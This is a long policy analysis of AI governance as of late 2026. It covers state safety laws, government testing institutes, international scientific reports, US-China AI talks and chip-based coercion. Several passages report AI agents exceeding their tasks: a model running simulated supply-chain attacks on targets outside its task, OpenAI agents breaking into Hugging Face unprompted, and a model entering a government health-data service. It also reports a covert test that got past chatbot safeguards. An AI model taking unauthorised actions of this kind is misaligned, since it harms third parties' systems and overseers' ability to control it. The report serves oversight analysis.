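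California is already revising its approach. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, ordered a review in September after the hackings. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the resulting recommendations, which are wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature has yet to act on them. Newsom has signed two related bills, one on organisations that independently verify AI systems and one creating a state register of AI auditors.

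### Whether Washington will override the states

Congress can override state laws, including SB 53, but attempts to do so have not yet produced a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which some state rules would yield to federal ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's view that neither a president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

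The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still. Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press described it as self-policing, and no court can enforce it. The accord depends on one president, the weakness that ended the 2023 order, and it lacks the legal force the order had.

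The most serious threat to the state laws was the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Most of what California, New York and Illinois have legislated falls in those three areas. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that a Republican legislator from Utah objected that the bar would last three years, "a lifetime in AI". He plans to reintroduce his own incident-reporting bill.

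In November the Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would expand incident reporting, and that the Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the outline has a better chance in 2027 than the original had, though Trump could still veto it. Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as stronger, which is easy when comparing a 72-hour reporting deadline with a 15-day one but harder when comparing audit requirements. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that governors would leave risks of national scope to Washington but keep authority over the use of AI in areas that states already oversee.

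### What would still work with many developers

These laws depend on courts having power over developers, not on who makes chips. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). The spread of AI capability to many small developers would weaken the laws directly, but new chipmakers in China would not.

The forms and the receiving offices would hold up best. A report to Cal OES or New York's office must give the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A company of any size could provide that. A federal law could build on these forms and offices. Both offices can accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict, though New York would still get copies of the reports.

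The rules on who must report are much less durable. A frontier developer is whoever trained the model, so a company that downloads a model and runs agents on it has no duty to report what they do. A developer that reaches the same capability with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations has no duty to report either. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The yearly review of the law's definitions can only recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature enacts them. Because New York and Illinois copied California's approach, the three states have much the same gaps, and each would have to amend its own law to close them.

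Funding could also become a problem. New York's law charges the office's running costs to large developers, so the office does not have to compete for state budget money every year. If frontier development moved to many companies with revenue under $500 million each, the office would have to oversee more companies while fewer paid its costs.

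## The record of government technical institutes

An agency that receives an incident report needs staff who can judge whether it is accurate and what it leaves out. Britain, the United States and the European Union have each hired AI specialists who could do this to work in a public body. All three bodies were set up in 2023 or 2024, and the politics around them have changed a good deal since, so they offer some evidence on whether a government's expertise lasts longer than its rules.

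### Staff, money and legal powers

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 so that developers would not be "marking their own homework" on safety. Its first task was to prepare to test powerful new models, including open-source ones, before release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), it is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ministers created it without legislation. It has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. But according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models under access agreements with the major developers.

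The American institute is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department, and now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) puts CAISSI's budget at $11 million, with a request for $28 million in fiscal 2027. IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million and considers even that far too small.

The European Commission set up its AI Office by a decision of January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The office's powers, however, come from the AI Act, which the Commission cannot change by itself. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

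| Body | Legal basis | Money | Staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Ministers' decision | £66m a year (about $89m) | Over 100 technical staff | Voluntary |
| CAISSI (US) | Commerce Department's decision | $11m a year | – | Voluntary |
| AI Office (EU) | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act | €46.5m (about $55m) on a 2025 estimate | 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety | Compulsory since August 2026 |

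The British figures come from the AI Security Institute itself. The European budget comes from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* and may not be an annual figure. The staff count comes from Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, which reports an answer by the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen.

The body with the strongest powers therefore has fewer than half as many people working on safety as the body with the most specialists, which has no powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office's workload has grown. Under a law that took effect in July 2026, it alone oversees AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, according to CADE's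 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

### What survived the changes of name

Conservative ministers founded the British institute eight months before Labour took power. In February 2025 the Labour government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. He said its work "won't change", but Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would no longer cover bias and free speech. The plans announced at its 2023 launch included tools to check training data for bias, so its mandate did get narrower.

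The institute continued its testing. It has now worked under three prime ministers, and Ian Hogarth has chaired it since its launch. Independent evaluators and several other national institutes now use Inspect, its open-source testing software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The software would remain available even if a British government closed the institute.

The American institute faced a harder test. President Trump left it open when he revoked Executive Order 14110, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new version "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The institute got its third name after a September 2026 order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

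The institute still exists, though the order that gave it its main job has ended. The reporting duty in the same order ended at once. Some of the institute's work has continued. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Scale AI published a test of how risky models are in chemistry, the first from its partnership with the centre.

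But the centre is in poor shape. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and nobody has taken the job permanently since. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, so outsiders now have little way of telling how much of its expertise is left. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

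This record covers only two cases over three years, and the British one is an easier test because both main parties wanted an institute. The American case suggests that politicians who oppose a rule may still find the experts who work on it useful, though they may not let those experts speak in public.

### What the testers found

AISI's work on hacking best shows what this expertise produces. On 1 December 2026 it published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its newest and hardest cyber test. The model finished in 5 hours and 18 minutes, used about $50 of computing, and devised attack tactics that the institute had not seen in earlier tests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI had planned to use the test for several months.

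In September the institute reported on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model carried out a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches its victim through a supplier, in 29.2 percent of runs. It did this without being asked, against targets outside the task. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Neither model had the protections that ordinary customers get, so the results are better evidence of what a thief could do with the weights than of what a subscriber could do.

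The December result also qualifies the idea that evaluation methods keep their value as AI spreads. A test that every new model passes can't be used to distinguish between them, and this test may have reached that point the first time it was used. The institute will stay useful only if its staff can write new tests quickly, so their skills matter more than the tests they have already written.

Good tests can also cost a lot. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI warned in July that cheap evaluations may understate how well a model can hack, because models do better with a larger computing budget. According to AISI, "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An institute with an $11 million budget will therefore tend to underestimate the danger.

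British ministers seem to use what the institute tells them. Prime Minister Andy Burnham saw the December results before they came out. He also received a warning from AISI's directors, made public at his request in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he told MPs the institute believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The government has since offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

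### Tests that need nobody's permission

If developers stopped cooperating, institutes could continue more of this work on open-weight models than on closed ones. An institute can download an open-weight model and run the same cyber tests as often as it can afford. It can also remove the safeguards itself with a little retraining, whereas OpenAI had to supply a version of Astra without them. The largest open models fit on four Nvidia B300 chips, which would cost about $184,000 at $46,000 each, an amount even CAISSI could pay.

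Testers can sign up as ordinary customers to test a closed model that is already on sale. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covertly tested four commercial chatbots this way and got past the safeguards of all of them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Such tests show what a malicious customer could obtain, but not what the model could do without its safeguards. The company can also suspend the tester's account.

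An institute can test a closed model before release only with the developer's help or under a law that compels it. The spread of AI doesn't reduce an institute's ability to test models that are already widely available, and it gives the institute more models to test without asking permission. But the institute could lose advance notice of new dangers. If open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, an institute limited to open models would learn of each new danger a few months late, at the same time as everyone else.

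### Seventeen days without American models

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK's AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had not given AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations.

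On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The hold lasted 17 days by the newspapers' dates, but the interruption was probably longer, because AISI's director had told a parliamentary committee about the missing Anthropic model earlier in September. The reversal lets companies share models with AISI again but does not require them to.

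Access to new models is a separate chokepoint from chips, which nobody used as leverage in this episode. Washington can cut off an ally's access because the leading developers are American. The EU's right to demand access is firmer because it rests on the size of the European market, which would still matter if many countries made AI chips. Like the EU's reporting duty, though, that right may not cover unreleased models.

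Low pay can weaken an institute gradually. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical people although it pays less than industry. AMC Insights puts pay for senior engineers on frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million a year, so the American centre's entire $11 million in funding would hire between 3 and 22 of them. The AI Office also competes with other governments for staff, and Transformer found that at least two of its staff had moved to AISI in 2025. Hogarth told Transformer that AISI has been able to act like a start-up inside government because its founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

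Ministers granted that freedom, and they can also take away independence. In October 2026 the Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, to report to its science director and the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. AP reports that some critics fear officials will soften findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The move may bring more money, but a finding that only the White House sees cannot help a court, a state regulator or a foreign government.

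### Evaluators inside the companies, and a task force

The companies have offered an alternative: in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators in its operations, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a company could see models in training and agents in use, which customers cannot. METR's count of the agents that attacked Hugging Face is an example of what outsiders can establish when they can examine a developer's records.

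But AP notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. A developer that found embedded evaluators embarrassing could remove them without breaking any law, and a new developer would not have to admit any. Embedded evaluators would last longer if the law required them. Illinois's audit rule will impose a roughly similar requirement from 2028, though an annual audit is a much lighter check.

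The federal government's newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and two other senior officials. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing published by then gave it authority over companies or a role in enforcing the White House accord. TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* reports that its charter gives it 120 days to make recommendations, including on how companies report breaches. Counted from the announcement, that period ends on 1 February 2027, though the administration could extend it. All four officials have other full-time jobs, so the Force will have to rely on others for technical judgement, and CAISSI is the obvious source.

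The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House released neither the text nor the measures testers would use. If the next administration dropped the framework, outsiders could not continue its work.

### Whether a statute would help

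Several American bills would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law. They include the House Science Committee's draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a broader bill from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, and a Senate bill that would also extend NIST's authority to hire technical experts until 2035. According to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), most activities under the Senate bill would be voluntary, so it would protect the centre's existence but not guarantee its access to models. Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a House bill on the centre, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

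Ministers once planned a bill to make Britain's institute an arm's-length body, eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reported. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). A Lords minister gave much the same answer that October.

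The history of the American Office of Technology Assessment is a reason not to expect too much from a statute. Congress created the office by law in 1972 to give members their own advice on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed it. By the 1990s it had about 200 staff and an annual budget of roughly $20 million. That is over $40 million in today's money, about four times CAISI's budget. It produced about 750 studies.

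Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress itself. Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment said it was slow and that other bodies could do its work. Congress stopped its funding in 1995 and the office closed that autumn, but the law that established it is still in force.

The Office of Technology Assessment's reports survived, and some demand for them remained. GAO began doing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated team in 2019, so Congress took more than twenty years to rebuild part of what it had closed within a year. In AI, where AISI's hardest test lasted about five hours, a government that let its testers go would face a similar delay.

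A statute would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing CAISSI unilaterally, and one that required publication might have kept its reports public, but it would not make Congress fund the centre. Charging large developers, as New York does for its new office, would protect CAISSI from annual budget fights but make its income depend on the companies whose models it tests.

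## The record of scientific assessments and talks between rivals

Britain's AI Security Institute can tell the prime minister what a new model does, but its findings help other governments only if they hear and trust them. Governments can build that trust cheaply by commissioning scientific assessments together, so that they at least argue from the same evidence, and by talking to their rivals, either officially or through experts who have no official authority. Neither depends on chips being scarce.

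### Two assessments of AI

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, chairs it. About a hundred experts contribute, and some thirty governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate members of an advisory panel. The advisers comment on drafts, but the writers decide what the text says. The report reviews what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well safeguards work, and deliberately recommends no policies.

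The International AI Safety Report appeared in an interim version in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. A yearly report struggles to keep up with AI. The first edition was finished in early December 2024, but before it came out OpenAI announced much better results from a new model, o3, so Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, had to add a note about them. The team published two shorter updates between the first and second editions, in October and November 2025.

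According to TIME magazine, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to support the 2026 edition of the report, although it had supported the first. The report came out anyway, with China still among its backers. It may be more vulnerable to a change of mind by the British government, because its secretariat is part of the UK's AI Security Institute.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a body with a broader mandate, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss policy. Each year the panel must write a summary report for the Dialogue that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay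 against. The first report was due in time for the first Dialogue, in Geneva that July, so the panel's record is too short to show whether governments will use its findings.

In a Chatham House study, Wilkinson and colleagues warn that UN negotiations by consensus tend to end at the lowest common denominator. This danger is greater for the Dialogue, where governments bargain, than for a panel of individuals writing their own report. Wilkinson and colleagues also argue that states cannot reach agreements without a shared basic assessment of the risks, which is a reason to keep both reports going. The two reports overlap a good deal, and Roytburg writes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that Bengio has also co-chaired the UN panel.

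### What the climate panel achieved

The obvious model for both reports is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. Volunteer scientists review the published research every five to seven years. Governments then approve the summary line by line, while the scientists check that it still matches the chapters underneath. This is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence finds it harder to dispute later. Governments can also remove things they dislike. In 2014 they cut one summary's figures on emissions by country income group.

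The IPCC has carried on despite pressure from two American administrations. In 2002 the Bush administration backed replacing its chair, Robert Watson, after ExxonMobil had complained about him to the White House. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the panel. The other members continued preparing its seventh assessment.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's first assessment, in 1990, helped bring about the UN climate convention two years later. Yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60 percent between 1990 and 2024. The panel settled much of the argument over whether people were warming the planet, but governments still had to decide who would pay to stop it. An AI panel could probably do no better, and it would have to work faster. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability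 would fall about 700-fold in the six years a climate assessment can take.

### Scientists who met without their governments

In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. They came as individuals and talked in private, and many of them could reach senior officials at home. The Pugwash conferences that followed became the best-known example of track-two dialogue, in which well-connected experts from rival states meet without representing their governments.

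Historians credit Pugwash with helping to move ideas between the United States and the Soviet Union. For example, the two governments could not agree on how to detect underground nuclear tests. In 1962 American and Soviet participants suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that would record tremors inside each country with few visits by foreigners. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December, but the dispute over inspections continued.

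The second case, missile defence, is stronger. American scientists argued that defences would only push the other side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this when he met President Johnson in 1967, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), credits contacts between scientists, at Pugwash and elsewhere, with helping to change Soviet minds, but finds that their influence depended on whether the Soviet scientists could reach the top leadership. Cost and technical problems with the Soviet system could also explain some of the change.

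Good access to leaders did not always lead to agreement. In 1967 Henry Kissinger, then a professor, passed messages from the US government to North Vietnam through a French scientist he knew from Pugwash and a French friend of Ho Chi Minh. The effort collapsed within months because the two governments were too far apart.

The closest equivalent in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Western and Chinese scientists, including Bengio. They met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, and issued a joint statement each time. The Beijing statement, the most specific, said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, and that none should seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its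 makers about these abilities.

These red lines gave scientists from rival countries a common list, but no one is responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed one. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being instructed to, but the Beijing statement covers only cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm, and it is unclear whether this one did.

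### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The official talks between the United States and China also followed informal ones. From 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing ran a dialogue on AI and national security for experts and former officials. In November 2023 President Biden and President Xi met at Woodside, California, and authorised official talks on the dangers of AI.

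Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Washington's leverage came from its chip controls, which also gave Beijing a reason to distrust what American officials said about safety.

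Six months later, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The published wording is narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. It does not cover, for example, an AI system that analyses radar data and alerts a general to incoming missiles. This was the two governments' first agreement on military AI. Experts had been discussing the subject for five years by then, but that doesn't prove their discussions led to the agreement.

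Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they did not seem particularly interested. Official talks lapsed until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, Washington had not issued a matching statement when CSIS wrote the analysis.

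Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first talks, in New York in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes them as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. A few days later, just before he met Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". The White House then published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

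Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would cover much more than the understanding in Peru, but it is less firm. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it was not in any written statement. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control, but does not mention the military. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

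Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI without saying what they would contain, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The next session of the dialogue was due by the end of November. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, the two sides had settled on 27 November and were preparing the session through their trade talks. In early December there was still no public confirmation that it had taken place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but their meeting was not the working session officials had promised.

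### What the incident channel still lacks

Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and got into a Chinese power grid. Beijing would see an attack from the United States, and Washington would need a quick and believable way to say it was an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either side would do this now.

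The governments have not said which incidents count, and three American specialists gave VOA different views. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

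These differences would have mattered in 2026. In June, before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health-data service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. The table applies each test to both cases.

| Test for an alert | Hugging Face (an American company) | Australian health data |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access in either country | Yes | No |
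| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | Probably not |
| Unexpected behaviour during AI research | Yes | Yes |

A narrow test for sending alerts would leave the channel unused until something terrible happened. A broad one would require Washington to tell Beijing about American companies' embarrassing failures, even those that did no harm in China, and officials would be tempted to skip those alerts.

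Staffing is also undecided. Triolo thinks each side would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in its existing AI safety institution. On the American side that would probably mean CAISSI, which has no permanent director. Officials can pass on only what they know, so Triolo says both countries first need laws that make companies report serious incidents. It is doubtful whether American state laws required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

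The governments have not settled what an alert would contain or how the recipient should respond. A useful warning might have to name the model, describe how it got in and list the systems it could reach next, but the same details could show a rival how to attack those systems. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival depends on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

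The two governments even describe the agenda differently. Bessent expects the dialogue to cover how to test models before release and how to keep humans in charge, but China's public summary listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Whether a cheap channel is worth having

The case for such channels is that they cost little and stay useful as AI spreads. In the earlier worked decision, a tool was worth building early only if it was likely enough to last. The same calculation can be applied to a channel, where the alternative is to improvise one during an incident. Suppose improvising would succeed 20 percent of the time, a permanent channel costs 0.05 units, and the other numbers stay the same. The channel is then worth setting up if it has more than a 21 percent chance of working when needed.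 If a working channel were worth only a tenth as much as the original tool, it would need a chance of about 34 percent.

The United States and China may not manage even that. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, Chinese officials did not answer American calls for hours. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In each case the channel failed when it would have been most useful, because Beijing treated talking as a favour it could withdraw.

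Washington and Moscow have done better, with a hotline since 1963. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff work around the clock and send notices in agreed formats. Because the centres handle routine traffic, such as advance notice of missile tests, staff get weekly practice and sending a message does not look like a concession. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

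In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before the first AI emergency. Governments could build this habit with small routine messages, such as notice of a large planned test of AI agents on the open internet. These would reveal little, and each would show whether the other side was still answering.

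Talks can have drawbacks besides their expense. The Los Angeles Times reports that some in Washington worry China will win concessions by pleading that it is behind in AI, as some Americans believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. But former officials interviewed in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) think the talks benefit the United States by giving it insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Both could be true. The worry matters most if officials start trading chips for promises, and less if they use the channel only for warnings, which would leave little to trade.

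The more immediate danger is that the AI dialogue depends on trade policy and on the two presidents getting along. In November, the United States tightened its rules on remote access to chips a few days before the Shenzhen summit, and the leaders still pledged more cooperation on AI. But the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the chip rules, and that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". If the Treasury and China's trade negotiators stop meeting, the AI talks could stop too, unless both sides have assigned technical staff to continue them.

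## Evidence that the infrastructure can be abused or protect incumbents

Chinese officials who suspect a trap in American proposals have some grounds, because governments can also use tools that check compliance to coerce others. A government that knows where every advanced chip is could use that knowledge against a rival or an ally, and one that can stop chips from running could do far more damage. Checks can also strengthen the companies that carry them out or can most easily afford them. A mistaken threshold or definition may also stay in force because it is hard to remove.

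### How commercial networks become instruments of coercion

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments gain this kind of power. As a network grows, newcomers gain most by connecting to whoever already has the most connections, so a few companies tend to become hubs on which everyone else depends. These companies are usually pursuing lower costs and larger markets, but the government with legal authority over them gains power that nobody planned to give it.

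A government that controls a hub can use it in two ways. One is the "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. The government collects the information that passes through the hub, as Britain did when it was the centre of world trade and insurance and could see where strategic goods were going. The other is the "chokepoint effect", in which the government cuts others off from the hub. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran that also penalised foreign companies, some with no presence in America. It could do this because so much of world finance depended on American institutions.

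Location checks and chip registers would add to the panopticon effect, and licences to run chips would add to the chokepoint effect. An off-switch would be more coercive than an export ban because it could disable chips that a hospital or a bank already uses, whereas a ban stops only future shipments.

A government can use a hub on its territory only if it has laws and agencies that can compel the hub to act. Farrell and Newman compare international bank messaging with the internet. In bank messaging, the United States and its allies could both collect information and exclude banks, as long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no domestic institutions for cutting another country off. A government's power therefore depends partly on what its own law allows, so legal safeguards have some prospect of working.

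American control over chips has had few such limits. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025) reports that the new terms gave the government 15 percent of the revenue. For the more powerful H200, President Trump announced a 25 percent payment, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). A payment doesn't make a chip less useful to China's military, so raising revenue became a second purpose of a security control. This is much milder than spying on customers or disabling their chips, and there is no public evidence that any government has disabled customers' chips. But buyers who have seen the terms change this often have good reason to doubt that an off-switch would be used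 only for its original purpose.

### Beijing's questions and Foster's plan

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, invoking Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information (TRT World, 2025). The regulator cited unnamed American experts who supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely (Tang, 2025). It also mentioned American lawmakers' call for chip tracking.

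Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a hard-wired control would be a permanent flaw beyond the user's reach and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company distinguishes this from optional software that the customer controls.

Neither account of the regulator's statement mentions any technical evidence, and Beijing had a commercial motive, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But a manufacturer cannot prove that its product has no hidden feature by denying it. The Chip Security Act had not moved in Congress since its introduction in May, yet it already gave Beijing a reason to question an existing product, so a governance feature can start to reduce sales before anyone has built it.

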